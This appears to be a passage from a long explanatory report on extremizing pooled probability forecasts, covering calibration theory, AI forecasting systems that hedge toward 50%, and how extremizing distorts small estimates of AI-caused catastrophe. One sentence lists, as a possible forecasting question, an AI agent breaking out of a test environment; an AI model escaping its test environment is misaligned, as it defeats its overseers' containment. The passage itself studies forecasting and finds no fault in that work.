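Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but their average is too low in the first row and too high in the second. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is underconfident, meaning that it stays too close to the base rate.

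Their explanation is that information makes forecasts vary, since a forecaster who knows only the base rate gives the same probability every time. A pooled forecast that used everyone's information would vary at least as much as the forecasts of the best-informed member. But an average of forecasts never varies more than the most variable of them, and usually varies less.

Extremizing can improve a group's average forecast even if each member reported as much uncertainty as their own evidence warranted, so the improvement doesn't show that the members hedged.

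### The calculation

Three forecasters give an event 50%, 75% and 90%. The mean of their probabilities is 71.7%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The three forecasts have odds of 1, 3 and 9. Multiplying them gives 27, and the cube root of 27 is 3, which is a probability of 75%. For n forecasters the formula is

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

Averaging the log odds and converting back gives the same answer. To extremize it, we raise the pooled odds to a power d:

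extremized odds = (pooled odds)^d.

With d = 2, the pooled odds of 3 become 9, so the forecast rises from 75% to 90%. A d of 1 changes nothing, and a d below 1 moves the forecast towards 50%. A forecast of 50% has odds of 1, so it stays the same for any value of d.

The geometric mean of the odds responds much more than the ordinary mean to forecasts near 0% or 100%. Suppose one person says 90% and another says 99.9%. If the second person says 99.99% instead, the ordinary mean stays at about 95%, but the geometric mean rises from 99.0% to 99.7%, which cuts the implied chance that the event will not happen by about two-thirds. This helps if the second person has strong evidence and hurts if they are careless.

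A forecast of 100% has infinite odds, so including it would make the pooled forecast certain too. Researchers often replace such forecasts with 99%, but Powell, Satopää and colleagues say in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* that they know of no principled way to choose the replacement. They average the probabilities and then extremize the result, which avoids the problem unless every forecaster is certain.

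### How much the evidence overlaps

The right value of d depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. The two people at 70% had entirely separate evidence, so d = 2 gives the correct 84%. If they had read the same evidence, the correct answer would be 70%, and d should be 1. With a 50% prior, n forecasters with completely independent evidence need d = n. Most real groups need a value between 1 and n.

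The forecasts may not reveal how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. In the coin example, two forecasters who both say 2/3 may have watched the same flip, in which case the pooled forecast should be 2/3, or separate flips, in which case it should be 4/5. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar conclude that anyone who pools forecasts has to make an assumption about the overlap.

One proposed model assumes that the world contains many small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against, and that the event happens if the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against. Each forecaster sees the total of some of the pieces. The model can be used to calculate how far to extremize for a given amount of overlap in the evidence forecasters see.

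An older theory assumes that forecasters all try to estimate the same true probability and make random errors. If so, the differences between them are only noise, and some kind of average is the natural way to combine their forecasts. But if forecasters differ because they have different information, an average wastes some of that information. Real disagreements presumably involve both noise and different information, which makes it hard to derive d from theory alone.

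### Moving away from a prior

Raising the odds to a power greater than 1 moves a forecast away from 50%, which makes sense only if the forecasters started from a prior of 50%. When two people both say 70%, their combined evidence can favor raising or lowering the probability, depending on the prior they share.

| Shared prior | Each person says | Independent evidence together supports |
|---|---|---|
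| 20% | 70% | 96% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 38% |

In the last row, each person found evidence against the event and lowered their forecast from 90% to 70%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would lower it much further, but ordinary extremizing would raise the forecast above 70%.

The general formula therefore measures the distance from the prior odds, o₀:

o = o₀ × (pooled odds / o₀)^d.

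When the prior is 50%, o₀ is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the pooled forecast should go up. With d = 2, the general formula gives 42%, while the ordinary formula, which extremizes away from 50%, gives 16%.

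Forecasters often share a prior that, unlike a region's rainfall record, nobody has written down. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, try to recover it by also asking each person to guess the average forecast of the others. People with evidence for the event expect that average to be somewhat lower than their own forecast, and people with evidence against it expect the average to be somewhat higher. Someone with no evidence beyond the shared prior expects the average to match their own forecast.

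For example, suppose that people who say 40% expect the others to average 58%, and people who say 80% expect 74%. A straight line through these points implies that someone who says 70% would also expect the others to average 70%, so 70% is the estimated prior. If the group's average is 60%, the private evidence points against the event, even though the average is above 50%.

Peker and Wilkening tested the method on 910 tasks, in which people judged scientific statements, the prices of artworks, American football trivia, and whether the largest city in a US state was its capital. The method produced better calibration than several alternatives. However, it requires a question that most forecasting surveys don't include. The tasks also had known answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

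### Choosing d in practice

Researchers usually choose the d that would have worked best on past questions. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, did this with forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Their estimate of the best d ranged from 1.161 to 3.921, which is wide enough that a pooled forecast of 70% could become anything from 73% to 97%. *Aggregating forecasts*, a discussion of the study, notes that the real forecasts did not fit the model's statistical assumptions, although the method still had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and some more complicated methods.

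The computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden looked for an extremizing factor that does not depend on past data. They imagine someone choosing a pooling method and an adversary then choosing how information is spread among the forecasters to make it perform as badly as possible. For a large group, the best protection against the adversary is to extremize by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

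This result assumes that each extra forecaster adds less information than the one before. The assumption is plausible but can fail. If two people each see a different one of two flipped coins and estimate the probability that the coins match, both will say 50%, yet together they know the answer. Extremizing can't recover that answer from two forecasts of 50%, whatever the value of d.

Neyman and Roughgarden wrote about estimates of quantities. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, applied their method to log odds and tested it on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. The table gives Brier scores for pools that weight recent forecasts more heavily.

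| Pooling method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized with the best d in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 |
| The same, extremized with Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 |
| The same, extremized with Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 |

The theoretical factor did as well as one that Sevilla fitted to these questions, which makes it less likely that extremizing only appears to work because researchers pick the factor afterwards. Moving forecasts away from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved "yes", helped about as much again. Sevilla admits that this result is a little misleading, because nobody knew the exact share beforehand, but finds signs that the share was fairly stable over time.

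Extremizing improves accuracy, but much less than giving more weight to recent forecasts does. The geometric mean of the odds scored 0.130 without recency weighting. Recency weighting improved the score by 0.014, and extremizing away from 50% improved it by a further 0.005.

Neyman commented that forecasters should choose the extremizing factor from evidence and use the theory only as a guide, since the theory covers the worst case rather than the typical one. He also suspects that one should extremize less when the forecasts are close together, because the forecasters probably share more information. That seems a reasonable default, but forecasters can also agree because separate evidence happens to point the same way. Satopää and Ungar describe a group whose members all say 90% for different reasons, so their pooled forecast should be higher than 90%.

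### Correcting a single source

The same calculation can correct one analyst or one agency. Psychologists usually write it as

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a),

where f is the stated probability and t is the corrected one. It follows that t/(1 − t) = (f/(1 − f))^a, so the formula raises the odds to the power a, just as extremizing a pool raises them to the power d.

We have a reason to expect a pooled forecast to be underconfident before we see any results, but to justify extremizing a single source's forecasts, we need a record showing that the source hedges.

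Mandel and Barnes had such a record for the Canadian intelligence analysts. They tried values of a from 1 to 3 in increments of 0.1. The best value, 2.2, reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Because the analysts' scale had only a few steps, they also rounded each corrected forecast to the nearest step, which left a gap of 4.6 points.

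The improvement is smaller than it sounds. The formula keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination, which was already excellent. It reduces only the miscalibration part of the Brier score, and the total falls from 0.074 to about 0.060.

The average also hides a flaw in the rounded version. Just as it turns 10% into zero, it turns 90% into certainty, although the formula gives only 99.2%.

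Mandel and Barnes chose the value of a and measured the improvement on the same 1,514 forecasts. With only one adjustable number and that many forecasts, the improvement is unlikely to be a fluke, but it does not show that 2.2 would suit the division's next forecasts. Analysts who learned that they had been too cautious might become bolder, and the same correction would then make their forecasts too extreme.

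Extremizing could be wrong from the start for another source. The defence officials whom Friedman surveyed were right 58% of the time when they said 90%. To turn 90% into 58%, a would have to be about 0.15, which moves forecasts strongly towards 50%.

### When extremizing makes forecasts worse

Extremizing moves every forecast away from 50%, so it makes the wrong ones worse. With d = 2, a pooled forecast of 60% becomes 69%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves by 0.065, and if it doesn't, the score worsens by 0.119. Extremizing therefore improves the average score only if events with a pooled forecast of 60% happen more than about 65% of the time, which is halfway between the old forecast and the new one.

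Extremizing with too large a d can make forecasts worse in ways that barely show in the Brier score. On about 850 Metaculus questions, extremizing the recency-weighted geometric mean with d = 2.5 changed its Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.115. Its logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, worsened from 0.370 to 0.386 (lower is better for both scores).

Extremizing can overcorrect when forecasters have seen each other's numbers. Suppose one person has evidence for 70%, and a second person with no evidence adopts the same figure out of respect for the first. Extremizing the pair to 84% counts the first person's evidence twice. Discussion may make each forecast more accurate, but it also spreads information around the group, so the pooled forecast needs less extremizing. A value of d that researchers fitted to people working alone will be too high for people who have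 discussed their forecasts.

Extremizing can also move a forecast further from the view of a well-informed minority. If nine people say 30% and one says 95%, the mean is 36.5%, and extremizing with d = 2 lowers it to 25%. The dissenter may be unreliable, or may be the only person who has read the relevant document.

Powell and colleagues try to use such disagreements by measuring the skewness of the forecasts, which is positive when a small group is far above the rest and negative when it is far below. Their formula shifts the pooled forecast towards the minority or away from it, depending on whether minorities were right in past data. It improved accuracy on geopolitical and general-knowledge questions but, like ordinary extremizing, it relies on new questions resembling the old ones.

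### AI systems that hedge

Developers of AI forecasting systems have adopted the same correction. The AIA Forecaster, built by a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs several AI agents that independently search the news and make forecasts. A supervising agent identifies their disagreements and searches for facts that could settle them. The system then raises the odds of its forecast to the power √3, the value from Neyman and Roughgarden's theory.

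Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, added this last step because they found that language models hedge towards 50%. They say a model may give 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. They suspect this comes from training on human ratings of the models' answers. Changing the models' instructions did little to help.

In one example, OpenAI's o3 model forecast whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and the model calculated a better than 99% chance that it would stand through any given week. The model reasonably made allowance for the Paris Olympics, which were about to begin, but then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge".

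Another example is less convincing. The model gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month, and the index rose. But the model had estimated the historical base rate at about 61%, so 60% may have been a good forecast.

Better evidence comes from the scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a standard test of AI forecasting, where the correction improved the AI's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The median superforecaster answer scored 0.1110, so the correction moved the AI from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead, although its final lead was too small to rule out chance.

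Alur and colleagues recognise that a fair comparison should correct the superforecasters' forecasts too. In hindsight, the best power was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI. With the fixed power of √3, the AI still performed better than the superforecasters did with their best power.

Each of the superforecasters' forecasts was the median of about eight people's answers. Partial information alone could explain why these medians needed extremizing, so the 1.72 does not mean that the superforecasters hedged as individuals. The AI forecasts were also pooled, usually from ten runs, but runs of the same model probably share more information than eight people do. Hedging by the model itself is therefore a more likely explanation for the AI's higher figure.

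Several AI models may also be less independent than they look. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically that if models' errors are correlated, the group's error may stop falling well before it reaches zero, even as more models are added. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports that weaker models can add useful information to a pool if they differ enough from the others. A developer would have more reason to extremize the combined forecast of a varied group of models than that of many copies of one model.

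A correction that suits one set of questions does not reliably suit another. When Alur and colleagues fitted a version of the correction to other ForecastBench questions from the same set, it scored 0.1071 (lower is better). When they fitted it to a different collection of questions, it scored 0.1104, losing about half of the improvement.

Extremizing did not help a later system from partly the same team. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the power of √3 to forecasts by GPT-5.1 on ForecastBench questions from mid-2026, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The old correction may have been too strong because the newer model hedges less than o3, or because the new questions were harder to predict and cautious answers were appropriate.

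Extremizing also magnified the model's contradictions. If a model gives 60% both to an event and to its opposite, the probabilities add up to 120%, and raising the odds to the power √3 increases the total to 134%. On the test questions, the average squared error of this kind rose by 61%. Yuan and colleagues had more success with a small language model that they trained to read the forecaster's reasoning on related questions and reconcile the answers. It improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when they showed it just the questions and probabilities. The reasoning evidently contained information about which forecasts to change, which a formula cannot use if it takes only the probabilities.

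Results for other models vary. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) found that recalibration helped Kimi K2.5 a little but made no clear overall difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi's gain was about twice as large without access to prediction-market prices, perhaps because those prices already keep its forecasts close to sensible values.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a fitted correction improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. This improvement alone does not show that the model had hedged, because a fitted correction can also fix overconfidence by moving forecasts towards 50%, or fix a directional error by shifting them all up or down.

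Evidence from football is also mixed. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents forecast the tournament's 104 matches, and all were underconfident about the result they considered most likely. But favourites won more often than the betting odds implied, so the agents may have looked cautious partly because the tournament had few upsets. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the football forecasts of seven models and found no consistent bias in either direction.

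AI models can greatly overestimate their own chances of success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model chose 87 open problems in geometry and estimated its chance of solving each one. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its estimates did help to identify which problems it was more likely to solve, but extremizing with √3 would turn a forecast of 62% into 70%, which is even further from its actual success rate.

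## What extremizing does to small estimates of catastrophe

Ordinary extremizing moves a forecast away from 50%, so it lowers every forecast below 50%. Most published estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are below 50%. Anyone who thinks the forecasters hedged, and extremizes their estimates to correct for it, will conclude that the risk is smaller than they said.

Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000, and separately the probability that it would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar's summary of the results, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

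| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Later estimates are also well below 50%. According to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the mean Metaculus forecast in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

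Extremizing turns a small probability p into roughly p to the power d, so with d = 2, one in a hundred becomes about one in ten thousand. With d = 2.5, the experts' 3% becomes 0.017%, or about one in 6,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about one in 1.1 million. This increases the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' from eight to nearly 190.

The choice of d matters far more for small estimates of catastrophe than for ordinary forecasts. Across the range of values that Satopää, Baron and colleagues estimated from geopolitical questions, an estimate of 3% becomes anything from 1.7% to one in 830,000.

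The result also depends on how we divide the question. With d = 2, a 3% risk over the 78 years to 2100 becomes 0.096%. If we instead spread the 3% evenly over the years, extremize each year's risk and add up the results, we get 0.0012%, about 80 times lower. Extremizing away from a small prior nearly avoids this problem, as long as we divide the prior among the years in the same way.

### Two camps and one number

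Suppose a minister wants a single probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 from the sceptics and concerned participants who spent eight weeks arguing about AI in 2023. The concerned group's final median was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Each group had 11 people, so weighting them equally seems fair.

The mean of the two probabilities is 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. The next table shows what happens when we extremize each with d = 1.5, using different priors.

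| Prior | Starting from the geometric mean of odds (1.7%) | Starting from the mean of probabilities (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (ordinary extremizing) | 0.23% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 6.7% | 54% |
| 0.0043% | 26% | 85% |

The last prior is the tournament superforecasters' median probability that something other than human activity, such as an asteroid, will cause extinction by 2100. All eight results come from the same two opinions and the same d, but they range from 0.23% to 85%, and half are higher than both camps' estimates.

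A higher prior produces a lower extremized estimate because a pooled forecast of 1.7% implies that the forecasters saw evidence of safety if they started at 50%, but evidence of danger if they started at 0.1%.

Neither prior fits the two groups well. A 50% prior implies that both once thought catastrophe as likely as not, and nothing in their arguments suggests they did. A 0.1% prior implies that the sceptics, who began the project at 0.10%, had learned almost nothing about AI risk, while the concerned group had found evidence that multiplied the odds by about 250. The sceptics would presumably reply that they had based their low estimate on evidence about how the world works.

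A reader of *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* suggested finding a better prior by using an earlier forecast on the same question, or by asking people who have trained in calibration but know little about the subject and treating their answer as the prior for the experts. Asking such people might work for elections, but estimates of AI catastrophe are unstable, at least among people without that training. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites a survey in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times apart, depending on how the researchers asked. With d = 1.5, a millionfold uncertainty in the prior odds makes the extremized odds uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

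Peker and Wilkening's method infers the prior from people's guesses about each other's forecasts. It looks more promising because the tournament collected such guesses, but it assumes that everyone started from the same prior, and the two camps apparently did not.

Even without extremizing, the choice between the two averages changes the answer by a factor of six. The geometric mean's sensitivity to near-certain forecasts is a particular problem here. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the extremes are the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. If "effectively zero" means one in a million, the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1%. If it means one in a billion, a distinction LeCun may never have considered, the result is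 0.03%. The mean of the probabilities is about 50% either way, but one alarmed person can dominate that average in a group of sceptics.

### Whether the reasons for extremizing apply

One reason to extremize is that averaging probabilities distorts forecasts near the ends of the scale. The tournament's published figures are medians, so they do not need this correction.

The other reason is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. By the end of the tournament, however, participants had shared much of it. They worked in teams, each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. The right d for these participants is therefore probably closer to 1 than it would be for people working alone.

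Some knowledge still seems to be unshared in the wider field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people more concerned. If so, sharing information would raise the pooled estimate, and ordinary extremizing would move it the wrong way. Alternatively, people who are already worried may be more likely to read about AI safety, in which case the pattern is weak evidence of what the unworried would conclude if they did the reading.

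More information may not help much when people disagree about how to interpret it. The two camps in the 2023 project understood each other's arguments but had different outlooks. If we think one outlook is right but don't know which, we should average the two probabilities, weighting each by the chance that its outlook is right. With equal weights, the sceptics' 0.12% and the other camp's 20% average to about 10%. If we are 90% sure that the sceptics are right, the average is 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.1%. We have no reason to extremize this average, because the two camps do not hold different parts of the evidence.

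Researchers also can't choose d in the usual way, by finding the value that worked best on past questions, because there are no past cases of human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

The tournament's organisers tried to compensate for the lack of outcomes with reciprocal scoring, which awards points on long-range questions for predicting other participants' answers. The best scorers gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 than other participants. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people. Someone might take this as evidence that everyone else should lower their estimates.

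The superforecasters' better scores are weak evidence. Hadshar notes that they outscored experts because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Karger and colleagues add that people with strong concerns about AI overestimated how worried others would be, which would have lowered their scores whether or not their concerns were justified. If we chose d to match the best scorers' views, we would be fitting it to opinion.

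### When the whole group errs in one direction

Extremizing can do the most damage when a group's estimate is on the wrong side of 50%. The domain experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning Olympiad gold, which it went on to win. Extremizing with d = 2 lowers their estimate to 0.9%.

Betting odds show the damage more clearly than the Brier score, which worsens only from 0.84 to 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible score. A bookmaker who trusted the original forecast would have offered about 11 to 1 against the gold medal, while one who trusted the extremized forecast would have offered about 113 to 1 and lost about ten times as much on each bet.

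Hedging toward 50% would have made the forecast more accurate here. That is true whenever an unlikely event happens, so one example does not prove that extremizing low forecasts is a mistake. Extremizing could still improve average accuracy over many questions. With d = 2, it moves a 3% forecast to 0.096%, which improves the expected Brier score if such events happen less than about 1.5% of the time and worsens it if they happen more often.

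For AI, however, there is particular reason to worry that extremizing moves small estimates in the wrong direction. The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress on all four benchmark questions, and some of their arguments for a low risk of extinction relied on slow progress. A survey after the tournament asked 78 superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world to a similar degree. Their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. On that assumption, their median estimate of human extinction by 2100 rose to 1%.

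The two questions differed slightly, since the later one did not specify that AI had to be the cause. Still, the answers suggest that underestimating the speed of AI progress could make an extinction estimate several times too low. Ordinary extremizing with d = 2 would lower the 0.225% further, to about one in 200,000, which makes little sense when the same people had expected too little progress.

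### The chance that the argument is wrong

A correction that produces odds of one in a million also runs into a more general difficulty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very small calculated risk is usually smaller than the chance of a mistake in the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

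If a safety report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is only P(X | A), the risk if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

The second half of the formula sets a minimum for the total risk. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is at least 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, however small the risk would be if the argument were sound.

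Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that flaws are common enough to matter. They cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The model can also be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. The underlying theory may be incomplete, too. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

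Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Physicists had estimated that the chance of a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The physicists had taken the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe a planet that had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and lowered the upper limit on the risk to one in a trillion per year. The example supports the claim that experts overlook flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

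This reasoning hardly changes the tournament's original estimates for AI. Adding the one-in-10,000 minimum raises 0.38% to about 0.39%. But if we first extremize 0.38% to one in 1.1 million, the minimum is more than a hundred times the extremized figure. So although Ord and colleagues' argument is a poor reason to call the superforecasters' estimate too low, it is a good reason not to lower it much.

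The 0.38% is an overall judgment, unlike the output of a physics calculation, so a good forecaster has already allowed for being wrong, and adding a further allowance could count the same doubt twice. Extremized estimates still need a further allowance, because extremizing adds an argument that the forecasters never considered, with its own assumptions about their prior and shared evidence. Suppose we are 90% sure that d = 2.5 is right for the experts' 3%, and otherwise would leave the forecast alone. Our estimate should be 0.9 × 0.017% + 0.1 × 3%, or about 0.32%, so a 10% doubt about the correction makes the answer almost 20 times the extremized figure. We do not have to guess the risk if the correction is flawed, since we can use the experts' own number.

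The weakest part of the original argument is its estimate of the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this risk should be for a collider, so they calculate how low it would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think assuming this without further argument would be too bold. A physicist could reply that most mistakes in a safety report would not make the Earth any easier to destroy. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists who assessed the collider gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, and argues that such a number means little when the chance of error is so much larger.

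*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that if we find a bug in a model that gives a politician a 99.9999999% chance of winning an election, we should return to whatever we believed before we saw the model, perhaps 50%. But someone who gives a ticket holder a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players need not raise the figure to allow for having misunderstood the lottery. A misunderstanding is as likely to favour any other player, so the prior is still one in a billion.

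The size of the minimum therefore depends on the prior, just as the result of extremizing does. If we responded to a flaw in the case for safety by falling back on the 0.0043% risk of extinction from natural causes, a 1% chance of a flaw would add only about one in 2.3 million to the risk. That seems too low for AI. A flaw in the sceptics' argument would be a reason to take the opposing camp more seriously, and its members put the risk at 20%, so 1% is not an excessive guess for the risk given a flaw.

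Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers a very high estimate of risk, just as it raises a very low one. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will destroy humanity needs to be almost as sure that their argument contains no serious mistake.

Critics also worry that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection to taking AI risk seriously and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That reply works for estimates such as 3%, but it would be much less convincing if everyone first extremized them to one in 6,000.

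Independent arguments can lower the minimum. If two independent arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge, and that even stable, uncharged ones would grow too slowly to matter, because otherwise they would already have destroyed dense stars. But 88 superforecasters who have discussed the same reasons for optimism do not provide 88 independent arguments, because a single mistake could affect them all.

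### Where extremizing could still help

Extremizing is much easier to justify when questions about AI harms will resolve within months or a few years. Such questions could include whether criminals will use an AI model in a cyberattack that closes a hospital, or whether an AI agent will break out of a test environment before a certain date. If an organisation asks enough of these questions, it can measure how often the events happen and whether its forecasters hedge.

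It should record people's forecasts before they discuss them, choose d using one set of questions and test it on later ones, and use the past frequency of similar events as the prior.

The prior matters here, as it did for rain. If 10% of the harmful events on past lists happened and the pooled forecast for a new one is 20%, extremizing away from 10% with d = 1.5 gives 27%, whereas ordinary extremizing, away from 50%, gives 11%. A company that used the ordinary formula would therefore estimate the risk at close to the past rate, even though its forecasters had put it at twice that rate.

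Some of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The 2030 results will add to the evidence about direction, but there will be too few to choose a d for small probabilities. Even a long record of forecasts about AI accidents would not be enough to choose a d for extinction, because a d that suits forecasts of 20% may be badly wrong at 0.1%, and forecasters who understand hospital cyberattacks may have no special insight into extinction.

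## When unequal stakes make hedging harmless or costly

An estimate of risk does harm only if it leads someone to a worse decision. Many hedged estimates don't, because the people who read them would have made the same choice anyway. Meteorologists have a simple model for working out when a wrong probability changes a decision, and it also applies to AI.

### The decision threshold

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain the model with Aesop's fable. When the boy cries wolf, six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10 to respond, which costs $60 whether or not there is a wolf. If a wolf comes and nobody responds, the village loses three sheep worth $200 each, or $600.

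In general, suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise happen with probability p. Taking the precaution costs C for certain, and going without it costs pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth taking. For the villagers it is 60/600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

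The formula assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles. The formula also assumes that we can put both losses on one scale, which is easy for wages and sheep but hard for delayed medicines and human extinction. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, derive the same threshold for someone deciding whether to cancel an event, also assuming that the forecasts are well calibrated. Underconfident forecasts violate that assumption but often lead to the same decision. The table shows three cases in which the loss is 1,000.

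| Cost of precaution | Threshold | Evidence supports | Assessor reports | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | None |
| 20 | 2% | 0.5% | 5% | Triggers a precaution with an expected net cost of 15 |
| 700 | 70% | 90% | 60% | Blocks a precaution with an expected net benefit of 200 |

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000. If the evidence supports a 0.5% risk but an assessment reports 5%, the expected loss appears to be 50 instead of 5. This error doesn't affect the decision to keep records of what an AI agent does if that precaution is worth taking at either figure. But it could lead a company to spend 20 on delaying a model's release to avoid an expected loss of only 5. Underconfidence can also make a large risk look too small. If the evidence supports 90% but the assessment reports 60%, the expected loss appears to be 600 instead of 900, so a drastic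 halt to AI development that costs 700 wrongly seems too expensive.

Underconfidence therefore matters only when it moves the estimate across a threshold for taking a precaution. Even then it does little harm if the probability supported by the evidence is close to the threshold, because taking the precaution and skipping it have nearly the same expected value there.

Hedging moves probability estimates toward 50%, so it can lead people to take a cheap precaution they don't need or reject an expensive one they do need. It can't lead them to reject a precaution they need if the lowest probability that would justify the precaution is below 50%.

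An assessor with many readers can't count on missing all their thresholds. If the readers all face the same loss and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average harm is

L × (reported probability − supported probability)² / 2.

This comes to about 1 for reporting 5% instead of 0.5%, and 45 for reporting 60% instead of 90%. The squared gap is the miscalibration part of the Brier score, so the score is a reasonable guide to how much a forecast harms a varied audience, but a poor guide to how much it harms a single company making one decision.

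### The argument for overstating risk

Some people think assessors should overstate the risk of catastrophe on purpose. Their argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can estimate the risk exactly, so any estimate may be too low or too high.
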